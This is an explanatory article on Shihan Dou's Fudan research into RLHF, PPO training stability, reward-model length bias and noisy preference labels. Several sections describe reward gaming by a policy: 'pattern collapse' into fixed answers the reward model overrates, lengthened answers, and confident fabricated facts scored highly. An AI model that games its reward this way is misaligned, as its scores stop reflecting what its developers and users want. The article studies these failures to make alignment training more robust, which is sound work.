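# Shihan Dou's research on RLHF, reward models and alignment training at Fudan

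## Dou's early work on dataset shortcuts, and how RLHF works

Shihan Dou is a natural language processing (NLP) researcher from the Fudan NLP Group in Shanghai. Since 2023, much of his work has concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons of responses. RLHF helped turn text predictors into usable assistants, but training can collapse, the learned reward can favour things nobody wanted, and human comparisons are expensive to collect. Dou and his co-authors have worked on all three problems. Most of the papers have many authors, some more than twenty. Dou leads some papers and is far down the author list on others, so his credit varies from paper to paper.

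### Career and other work

Dou earned a bachelor's degree in information security at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 2021 and then became a postgraduate student at Fudan under Xuanjing Huang, according to his biography on the conference-talk site Underline. Huang heads Fudan's NLP lab. Dou's earliest papers, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists from 2020 on, are on software security, specifically detecting code clones (duplicated pieces of code) and Android malware.

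Dou clearly works with Tencent now, but his profiles and papers don't establish whether he is an employee, an intern or an outside collaborator. On his undated GitHub profile, he describes himself as a student in the Fudan NLP Group focusing on reward modelling and alignment. By mid-2026 his account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, belonged to the Tencent organisation and had published a Tencent dataset. The two benchmark papers he led that year list joint affiliations with Fudan and Tencent's Hunyuan team, which builds the company's language models, but don't assign authors to either.

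Dou has also published on subjects other than RLHF. He was twenty-first of 29 authors on *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a Fudan-led survey of systems in which a language model plans and acts. He was first author of *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection* (2023), which found that advanced models were better than existing detectors at recognising code that does the same job in a different form. He also co-authored EasyJailbreak (2024), a framework for testing how well models' safety training resists jailbreak attempts.

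*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether language models can learn something new from material they are given. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that was probably not in the models' training data, such as the complete legal system of an invented country. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no questions about the answers. Another language model grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric for that task. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the context, the solving rate fell below 1%, so the tasks depend on it. Dou shares first authorship with Ming Zhang and Zhangyue Yin.

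Those figures are low partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. A task has 16.6 rubrics on average, so a model that met each one independently with 92% probability would pass all of them only about a quarter of the time. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a sequel with messier material such as group chats and fitness logs, shows the effect directly. Its best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of tasks under the strict rule, but about 77% when meeting 60% of the rubrics was enough.

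Scores on the original test had barely moved by July 2026. *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reported figures from Tencent's own comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8 and Tencent's Hy3 scored 23.8. The one-point gap means little, since some models in the original study varied by more than a point between runs. Tencent also helped build the test on which it compared its own model with others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its CL-bench results from the public leaderboard. The July figures do not cover models released since.

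Dou's opinions on alignment come from co-written papers, so the wording is the team's. His alignment work began with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), on which he is an equal first author. In it, Rui Zheng, Dou and 25 colleagues call alignment a "vague and confusing topic" and, following OpenAI, want more safety progress relative to capability progress. In the CL-bench paper, Dou and colleagues argue that developers have focused on models' ability to reason from what they learned in training and neglected their ability to learn from context. They think better context learning could offer an alternative to fine-tuning, which is costly and can make a model forget earlier skills.

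### Shortcuts in language datasets

At Fudan, Dou turned from software to text and studied spurious correlations, a problem that later came up again in reward models. A correlation is spurious when a feature predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. A standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second. In the usual training data, when the second sentence consists entirely of words from the first, the answer is mostly yes, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. That model would also wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test from cases like this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). BERT, a standard language model of the time, did far worse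 than chance on the cases where the shortcut fails.

A common remedy was to find the training examples that a shortcut could solve and give them less weight. This also discards anything else the model could learn from those examples. Dou, Zheng and colleagues instead worked on the model's features, the numbers in the vector that represents its input. Their paper, *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, appeared at the COLING conference in 2022 with Dou as first author.

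Suppose one feature tracks shared words, another tracks who did what to whom, and the two vary together in the training data. The classifier can then rely on either. The method weights the training examples so that the features no longer vary together. Covariance detects only linear relations, so the method first passes each feature z through random cosine functions, √2 cos(ωz + φ), known as Random Fourier Features. If the covariances between many such functions of two features are all near zero, the features are close to independent.

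An independent feature can still be useless, so a second step adds a term based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This term pushes the model towards features relevant to the task. On two language-understanding tasks, the method did better than the other debiasing methods it was compared with.

*Kernel-Whitening*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference the same year with Songyang Gao as first author and Dou as second, removes correlations by transforming the features directly. Whitening subtracts the mean μ from each sentence vector z and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

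z̃ = (z − μ)W, with WWᵀ = Σ⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix of the original features. After the transformation, every feature has variance one and no two features are linearly correlated. To handle nonlinear relations, the method works in a space defined by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Comparing every sentence with every other would take too much computation, so Gao and colleagues use the Nyström approximation, which relies on a small sample of comparisons. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. BERT improved significantly on test data unlike its training data and kept its accuracy on familiar data.

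Both methods have the advantage that nobody needs to name the shortcut in advance. But we cannot tell from statistics alone which of two correlated features is the shortcut. Shared words do carry information about the label in the inference data, so a preference for informative features cannot rule them out by itself. Reward models have the same problem. People who compare two answers often choose the longer one, and a model trained on their choices can end up scoring answers by their length.

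### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Such a model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the method that much of the later work follows.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to give those answers high probability. The resulting SFT model can follow instructions, but its training examples only show acceptable answers, not which of two answers is better.

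To get that information, developers have a model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. The two answers and the choice make up a preference pair. Comparing answers is easier than scoring them. Two people who disagree on whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten may still agree that it is better than another.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Its training relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

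P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The pairs that the model gets wrong therefore affect its training most, including pairs where the human label was wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

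Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training does not simply maximise that score. It maximises the score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability under the policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the SFT model gave it 0.1. The log ratio is 1.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.16 points. Fifty such tokens add up to a penalty of 8 points, which could cancel a large gain in score.

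The penalty exists because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become guesswork far outside that range. It does not remove the danger. In theory the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.1, if the reward model overrates an answer by half a point, that answer becomes e⁵ (about 150) times more likely relative to other answers than it should be. Raising β reduces that error, but it also makes the policy learn less from correct scores.

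The reward model gives one score for a whole answer, but training adjusts the probability of each token, so it also has to estimate which tokens deserve credit. A value model, also called the critic, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is how much better a token choice turned out than the value model predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how far each update moves the policy.

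The usual setup keeps four models in memory:

- the policy, which writes the answers and changes during training
- the value model, which also changes during training
- the reward model, which stays fixed
- the reference model, a fixed copy of the SFT model that supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty

The weights of four models with seven billion parameters each take 56 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The policy and the value model also need several times their own size in additional memory for the quantities tracked during training. The policy learns from the value model's predictions while the value model is still learning, so errors in one can cause errors in the other.

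## The 2023 report on stable PPO training, and what followed

### How a PPO update works

In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy several times on that batch. The size of each adjustment depends on each token's advantage and on how far the token's probability has already changed.

The advantage starts from the value model's prediction error at each token:

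δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the predicted future reward before the token, V(s_{t+1}) is the prediction after it, and r_t is any reward given at that token. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.6, and the token receives no reward. The error is then +0.6, which suggests that the token improved the answer.

That suggestion is only as good as the value model, so PPO usually adds the errors at later tokens with shrinking weights. This is called generalised advantage estimation:

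A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the advantage relies entirely on the value model's next prediction, including its mistakes. With λ = 1, it is the total reward that followed minus the original prediction. This estimate is noisy because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterwards. A common compromise is λ = 0.9, which counts an error ten tokens later at about 35% of its size.

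PPO next compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Their ratio is ρ, and PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function cuts off any ratio outside the range. Suppose ε is 0.2, the advantage is 2, and the token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped value would be 3.0. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 gives 2.4, and PPO uses the smaller number. Raising the probability further would still give 2.4, so the policy gains nothing by it.

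If the advantage were −2 instead, the two values would be −3.0 and −2.4, and PPO would again use the smaller one, −3.0. This is the unclipped value, so the update can still lower the probability of a bad token whose probability has gone up.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes within a round, but not across rounds, because each round starts from the updated policy. If a token's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten rounds, it would end up about six times as high. The KL penalty is based on the distance from the original SFT model, so it can restrain this cumulative drift.

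### Part I and pattern collapse

In July 2023, few people outside the large companies could get PPO to work reliably on language models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, examined PPO closely to find out which details mattered. Dou is an equal first author and one of the paper's four corresponding authors. The team also released its code and its Chinese and English reward models.

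Most of the experiments used a Chinese model with seven billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on a million instruction examples, then ran PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. Because each run was expensive, the team used a subset of the Chinese data for the comparisons and stopped runs once it had seen enough to compare them.

With ordinary PPO, the training curves looked healthy, with the reward rising and the loss converging. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of the SFT model, higher rewards did not correspond to better answers. The policy had found fixed ways of answering that the reward model scored too highly, which the team called pattern collapse. The distribution of rewards kept its original shape while training was stable, then grew a long tail after the collapse.

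Reward and loss could not reveal this, because both depend on the reward model's scores, and those scores were the problem. Zheng and colleagues recommended watching the policy's output directly, using three measurements:

- **Perplexity**, which is low when the policy gives its own tokens high probability. If every token had probability 0.5, perplexity would be 2; at 0.9 it would be about 1.1. Collapsed policies had unusually low perplexity because they kept producing the same patterns.
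- **Answer length**, which rose across the board after collapse.
- **KL divergence from the SFT model**, which shows how far the policy has moved from the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

These metrics can warn of trouble, but they don't measure quality. A longer answer may be better, and the team found it hard to distinguish two models of similar ability this way. Still, sharp changes in all three metrics coincided with the point where reward scores stopped matching human judgments, and those changes can be detected without reading the answers.

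### Which changes made PPO stable

The team then tested adjustments that researchers had used for PPO in games and robotics, beginning with the scale of the rewards. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made almost no difference to training. Also subtracting the mean and clipping the result kept training steady for a while. With a clipping limit of 0.3, an answer three standard deviations above average counts as only 0.3 standard deviations above. But perplexity, length and KL divergence still drifted in the same direction, which suggests that these changes only postponed the collapse.

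Normalising and clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Some adjustments also interfered with each other, particularly changes to the advantages and changes to the value model's loss. The team advised controlling the rewards and not adding more adjustments of the same kind.

The KL penalty made the largest difference. The team subtracted it at every token with a weight of 0.05. Anthropic had earlier seen little effect from the penalty, but had used a weight of 0.001, which is 50 times smaller. A drift that incurred a penalty of 8 points at the higher weight would incur only 0.16 at the lower.

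With the penalty, the policy could train for much longer. Its answers improved noticeably while its KL divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero, so good results did not require a large change in the model. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards and more drift. Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect and did not provide the same stability.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens, can also prevent collapse. But the team had to limit the bonus carefully, and changing that limit by 10% made training fail. Even a well-tuned bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty.

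PPO failed when the policy had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model's language ability deteriorated badly. The starting point mattered much less for the value model, which reached similar results whether it started from the reward model or the SFT model. Training the value model alone before changing the policy did help, since early updates otherwise rely on advantages from a model that has barely learned its task.

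The resulting recipe, PPO-max, combines these choices:

- Normalise the rewards with their historical mean and variance, then clip them.
- Subtract a KL penalty at every token.
- Start the value model from the reward model and train it before PPO begins.
- Limit the size of each gradient and clip the value model's loss.
- Keep only a small store of past answers, so that the policy learns from recent ones.
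- Mix in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, to preserve what the model knew.

The report's contribution was to test these existing techniques together on language models and publish a combination that kept training stable for 10,000 steps.

### What PPO-max achieved

Human judges compared PPO-max models with the SFT models they were trained from. On English harmlessness prompts, the judges preferred the PPO-max answer 62% of the time and the SFT answer 5%. The margin was much smaller on helpfulness, at 44% to 30%. GPT-4's ratings were broadly similar, with more ties on the harmlessness prompts.

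The team also compared its models with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. The English model lost 45% of comparisons before PPO and 24% after it, while the Chinese model lost 37% before and 29% after. Zheng and colleagues describe the models' alignment as comparable to ChatGPT's in the introduction, but acknowledge in the detailed results that their models still lagged behind.

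These comparisons show that RLHF with PPO-max improved on supervised fine-tuning. The judges did not compare finished PPO-max models with the best checkpoint of ordinary PPO, so the results don't measure how much of the gain came from the stabilising changes. The evidence for the individual changes comes from the training curves.

PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 subjects. Adding pretraining text to the PPO stage recovered part of the drop. The published recipe includes that text, but the C-Eval comparison treats the model trained with it as separate from PPO-max.

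The team acknowledged that it had not studied how model size or the amount of data affected the results, that it had only modest preference data, and that it relied on human and GPT-4 judgments instead of a wide range of benchmarks. It had also aimed for stability more than final quality, and warned that a stable run does not guarantee a better model. It found no measurement that could predict during training how good the final model would be. All the methods changed answer length and perplexity in similar ways early on, which the team took as a possible sign of bias in the reward model, a problem that a better optimiser cannot fix.

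### Three related methods

Dou and his colleagues soon worked on other weaknesses of this approach. One is that PPO maximises the average reward, so a policy can do well by improving on easy prompts and neglecting hard ones. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to make performance more even across easy and hard prompts. Dou is the fifth author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2024.

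Their method adds a classifier to the value model and trains it to sort answers into two groups whose average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then loses reward in proportion to the variance between the groups. The groups need no labels in advance and can change as the policy improves. The method also weakens the KL penalty for answers in the harder group, giving the policy more room to explore. On prompts that invited harmful answers, GPT-4 preferred the method's output to that of PPO with an ordinary KL penalty in 40.4% of cases, and preferred PPO's output in 25.9%.

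*Linear Alignment* avoids training altogether. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, with Dou as fourth author, run the model twice at each token, once with a written preference such as "the user is a child" and once without. The difference between the two outputs shows which way the preference pushes the model, and the method adds a larger step in that direction:

adjusted scores = original scores + α × (scores with the preference − original scores)

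In this simplified form of the update, if a token's score is 1.0 without the preference and 1.4 with it, an α of 3 raises the score to 2.2. The team derived the adjustment by treating the reward as linear near the original output and limiting how far the output could move. This gives a direct formula that replaces many rounds of training.

The paper appeared at ICML in 2024. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method beat the unmodified Vicuna-7B in 40.9% of comparisons and lost in 19.0%. It needs no reward model, but it can only amplify a preference that the model can already interpret. If the written preference pushes the model in the wrong direction, the method increases the error.

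The loss of knowledge seen on C-Eval after PPO can also happen earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. In *LoRAMoE*, published at ACL, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that adding large amounts of instruction data made models better at the trained tasks but damaged the factual knowledge they had learned before.

*LoRAMoE* freezes the original model and adds several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights. A router sets how much each adapter contributes for a given input, and training pushes some adapters to specialise in using the model's existing knowledge. In experiments with up to five million training examples, the method improved task performance while preserving that knowledge. The method protects the model during supervised fine-tuning, so these results alone do not show that the same design would prevent losses during PPO.

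### Does PPO need a value model?

Other researchers questioned whether RLHF needed an algorithm as complex as PPO. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that an SFT model is already a good enough starting point for a much simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. REINFORCE makes answers that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The baseline can come from other answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't require a value model.

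Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the same idea. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but removes one of its two trained models, which saves a lot of memory. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training on a correct answer reinforces its useless steps along with its useful ones, and a wrong reward affects the whole answer.

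In *VRPO* (2025), Zhu, Dou and colleagues responded by making the value model stronger. They argue that real rewards are often wrong, and that a value model that learns from many answers can smooth out some of the errors before they reach the policy. Dou is the second of three equal first authors on the paper, a collaboration between Fudan and the phone maker Honor that was accepted for ACL 2026.

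The method first forces the value model to compress its input. The model turns its features x into a random vector z, and a small network predicts the future reward y from z alone. The loss is

−log q(y | z) + β · KL(p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes information in z, growing as the distribution of z moves away from standard random noise. This design, called an information bottleneck, favors keeping a detail of the answer only if it improves the prediction by more than it adds to the penalty.

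A second addition keeps the value model's features tied to the meaning of the text. A frozen language-model output layer turns those features into token predictions, and two extra losses make the predictions more certain and more accurate. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they applied these losses to 80% of the tokens, chosen for their uncertainty. On four maths tests, the bottleneck alone averaged 38.5%, the extra losses alone about 39.3%, and the combination 42.4%.

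In principle, the bottleneck filters out random errors more easily than consistent ones, a weakness similar to that of Dou's earlier methods for removing shortcuts. If a faulty reward model consistently favours long answers, length does predict the reward, so the value model can predict better by keeping information about length.

The dialogue experiment tested this with a learned reward model and customer-service conversations from Honor. GPT-4o rated the answers on three measures of completion, and the table shows the average of the three measures, in per cent, at different points in training.

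| Method | Start | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 200 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.87 | 83.63 | 48.10 | 39.10 | 36.27 | 36.17 |
| PPO | 85.87 | 88.17 | 81.40 | 52.40 | 48.07 | 40.13 |
| PPO with an improved reward model | 85.87 | 85.47 | 81.00 | 55.53 | 49.77 | 47.67 |
| VRPO | 85.87 | 88.13 | 88.07 | 85.33 | 83.77 | 83.80 |

VRPO prevented the collapse. Its answers stayed about the same length, while PPO's and GRPO's grew sharply, as in the 2023 experiments. But its best score was no higher than PPO's at step 50, and its final score was lower than that of the model it started from. Someone who tested PPO regularly and stopped at the right moment would have got an equally good model, so VRPO's advantage is that it matters much less when training stops.

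For maths and science, the team trained on answers chosen by majority vote among the model's own attempts, many of which were wrong. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged 22.4% across seven tests before this training. GRPO lowered its average to 14.4% and PPO lowered it to 20.6%, while VRPO raised it to 25.1%. With the stronger Qwen3-8B, VRPO reached 38.1%, compared with 35.2% for GRPO and 34.6% for PPO.

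Improved methods without a value model came much closer. λ-GRPO, which changes how much weight GRPO gives to answers of different lengths, scored 24.1% on the weaker model. On the stronger one, it scored 37.5% in one of the paper's tables and 38.0% in another. VRPO's lead of well under one point on the stronger model is weak evidence that the value model is essential, especially since AIME 2024, one of the tests, has only 30 problems. Training Llama 3.1-8B on these noisy labels made it worse at maths with every method, though the drop was smallest with VRPO.

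Independent results from 2025 suggest that a value model is optional but can be useful when it is well trained. DeepSeek got strong results without one by training its R1 reasoning model with GRPO. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues, in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), got stable training from plain PPO with a value model and no KL penalty. Their rewards came from checking answers against known solutions, which leaves less for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model does. PPO therefore does not always need the KL penalty that was crucial in the 2023 experiments.

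In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yufeng Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced PPO's failures on long reasoning problems partly to a badly initialised value model. Training the value model beforehand helped, as it had in the Fudan team's tests. ByteDance's follow-up, *VAPO* (2025), scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a value model. Both papers used rewards from checked answers, so they support careful training of the value model but don't test VRPO's claim that it can correct for unreliable rewards.

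## What reward models learn wrongly, 2023 to 2026

### Errors in the first reward models

PPO-max stabilised training but could not correct errors in the reward model itself. Zheng and colleagues found such errors when they examined the test pairs where their reward models disagreed most with human labels.

In the Chinese data, when the reward model scored the worse answer higher, that answer was much longer than the better one and tended to contain invented facts. For example, one prompt asked who Zou Kai is. The better answer correctly described him as a gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The other said he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the 2000 Sydney Olympics, but the reward model scored it significantly higher.

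The English model gave low scores to answers that admitted lacking information and high scores to confident answers that contained mistakes. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, one answer asked for more details and another called the dish a porridge and pointed to an article. The human label marked the first as better, but the model scored the second higher. Neither answer contained a recipe, so it is unclear what a model should learn from this pair.

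Accuracy on test pairs did not show how useful a reward model would be. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of a pass through the data, the models were roughly as accurate as after a full pass. But PPO gave poor results when it started from the 200-step model.

One reason this can happen is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while PPO also depends on the size of the gap. Noam Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make RLHF extremely slow if it gives the policy's answers very similar scores. Their result doesn't establish what went wrong with the Fudan checkpoint.

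### Longer answers, higher scores

The Fudan team started with the length problem. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues, with Dou as fifth author, scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model with an ordinary reward model and plotted the scores against length. Longer answers tended to score higher. On separate evaluation data, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the underlying model, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Length explained only part of the variation in scores, but a policy can exploit even a small bias if lengthening an answer is easier than improving it.

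To fix this, the team trained two reward models together, an approach known as a product of experts. The main expert has seven billion parameters and the bias expert has 560 million. The bias expert's smaller size and higher learning rate push it towards simple patterns. The team also added random noise to its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words. The noise obscures the words' meaning but doesn't change their number, so the bias expert can still detect length.

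Training multiplies the two experts' outputs and fits the product to the human choices, which is roughly like adding their score gaps. Suppose the main expert gives two answers equal scores and the bias expert scores the longer one two points higher. If people chose the longer answer, the combined loss is only 0.13, and the main expert learns little from the pair. If they chose the shorter one, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the main expert to score that answer higher based on something other than length. PPO then uses only the main expert, since keeping the bias expert would put the preference for length back into the reward.

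With a model fine-tuned on Alpaca instruction data, ordinary PPO made answers 34% longer than the SFT model's, while the new method made them 14% longer. Human judges scored the new method at 57.5% against ordinary PPO and 54.2% against the SFT model, with ties counted as half a win. The smaller margin over the SFT model suggests that ordinary PPO had made the answers slightly worse.

However, the two experts did not separate cleanly. With BLOOMZ models of 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert matched the human choice 66.7% of the time and the main expert 67.5%. Either length predicts human choices almost as well as everything else the main expert learned, or the bias expert picked up much more than length, in which case discarding the bias expert also discards useful information. The correlation between length and score fell with all three underlying models but did not disappear, and Shen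 and colleagues acknowledge that their method only reduces the bias.

Independent work from the same month suggested that length mattered even more. Prasann Singhal and colleagues, in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward across three settings. Using a reward based only on length in place of the reward model, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The preference for length is hard to treat as a simple error, because either longer answers really were better or the evaluators had the same bias as the reward model.

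Lichang Chen and colleagues later used a similar two-part design in *ODIN* (2024). Their reward model has two output layers on shared features. Training makes one output correlate with response length and reduces the other's correlation with it, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. *ODIN* targets length explicitly, whereas the Fudan method relies on a small, noisy model to capture length bias.

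### Finding bad labels by vote

The kleicha example points to the labels as another source of error. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Binghai Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried to find the bad labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Dou is fifth of the paper's 27 authors.

The team trained ten reward models on the data and had each of them score both answers in every pair. The preference strength of a pair is the average gap:

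strength = (1/10) Σ [r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)]

A negative strength means the models scored the rejected answer higher on average. This can happen even for pairs in the training data, because a model that learns a general pattern from many pairs may not memorise the exceptions. About 25% of the pairs had negative strength.

As an outside check, the team sorted the validation pairs by strength and compared the human labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% of those with the highest strength. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* describes the released version, which includes every model's scores and GPT-4's labels for the 17,000 validation pairs.

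The evidence of outright error is strong only at the bottom of the ranking, so these figures don't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Many of the negative strengths are close to zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the human label about half the time. Such pairs may contain two equally good answers.

The team also trained reward models on separate slices of the data. Training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength harmed performance on the validation set, and training on the next 20% left accuracy at about 50%, no better than guessing. The stronger pairs were useful, but the top 10% alone did not produce the best model, probably because a model learns little about close comparisons from very easy ones.

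The simplest correction is to flip the labels of the worst pairs. Take a pair with a strength of −5.86, and suppose a reward model has exactly that gap between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is

as labelled: log(1 + e^5.86) ≈ 5.86
after flipping: log(1 + e^−5.86) ≈ 0.003

With its original label, this pair contributes as much loss as eight pairs on which the model is undecided, and it pushes the model towards what is probably the wrong answer. Flipping the label removes almost all of this effect. But flipping doesn't help with pairs near zero, where the new label is about as likely to be wrong as the old one.

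Label smoothing suits those ambiguous pairs better. It treats each label as probably right instead of certain:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 and rises beyond that, so one doubtful label can no longer push two scores far apart.

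The third correction, an adaptive margin, demands a larger gap for pairs with a stronger preference. Meta had used margins in its Llama 2 models, basing them on how strongly annotators said they preferred one answer. The Fudan team used preference strength instead, which needs no extra annotation. In Llama 2's form, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

With a gap of 1 and a margin m of 2, the loss is 1.31, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training keeps widening the gap. A negative margin lowers the loss, so the model can score the answer labeled as better below the other one with little penalty.

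The Fudan report prints the margin outside the log-sigmoid, where it would only add a constant to the loss and leave the gradient, and therefore the trained model, unchanged. The margin can have contributed to the results only if the team's code put it inside the log-sigmoid, as Llama 2's did.

On harmlessness prompts, the policy trained with soft labels (also called label smoothing) and the margin won 69% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 7%. The gain is large, but voting among the ten reward models, like VRPO's bottleneck, catches random errors more easily than consistent ones. All ten learned from the same human choices, so if annotators regularly preferred longer answers, the pairs in which they chose the longer answer would get high positive strengths. Using GPT-4 as a judge is only a partial safeguard, since language models can also favour long answers.

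Later researchers have looked for other ways to set the margin. *APLOT* (2025) derives it from optimal transport, a measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. The method outperformed several existing reward-modelling techniques on familiar and unfamiliar data.

### When the policy outgrows its reward model

Even a reward model with perfect training labels becomes less reliable as PPO moves the policy's answers away from the reward model's training data. Collecting new human comparisons after every round can solve this, but it is slow and expensive. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes adapting the reward model with the original preference pairs and unlabelled answers from the new policy. Dou and Yan Liu are equal first authors. The Part II report also covers the method, and a revised paper appeared at AAAI in 2025.

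The revised paper *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues, shows the problem using 1,000 prompts. The team sampled two answers to each prompt from the policy and measured the difference between their reward model scores. The differences shrank during training, and after PPO most pairs received nearly equal scores. The team concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. But PPO can also make a policy's answers more alike, as it does in pattern collapse, and similar answers should get similar scores, so the measurement alone cannot separate the two causes.

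MetaRM measures how far apart the scores are with a quantity J. For k answers to one prompt,

J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|r_i − r_j|), summed over all pairs of answers

J needs no human labels, because it depends only on the size of each gap and not on which answer is better. The experiments used five answers per prompt. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a trial step that increases J, giving temporary parameters θ′ = θ + η∇J.
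2. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss on the original preference pairs at θ′.
3. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters θ, and discard θ′.

The original pairs are needed to set the direction of the preference, because increasing J alone could spread the scores apart in the wrong order.

Dou and colleagues explain that the method learns more from pairs that also help to separate the new policy's answers, but their formulas seem to concentrate the update on preferences that would suffer if those answers' scores spread apart. If the trial step widens the gap in a correctly ordered preference pair from 1.0 to 1.5, the Bradley–Terry loss gives that pair a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.27. If the trial step narrows the gap to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.38. This might still be a good way to train a reward model.

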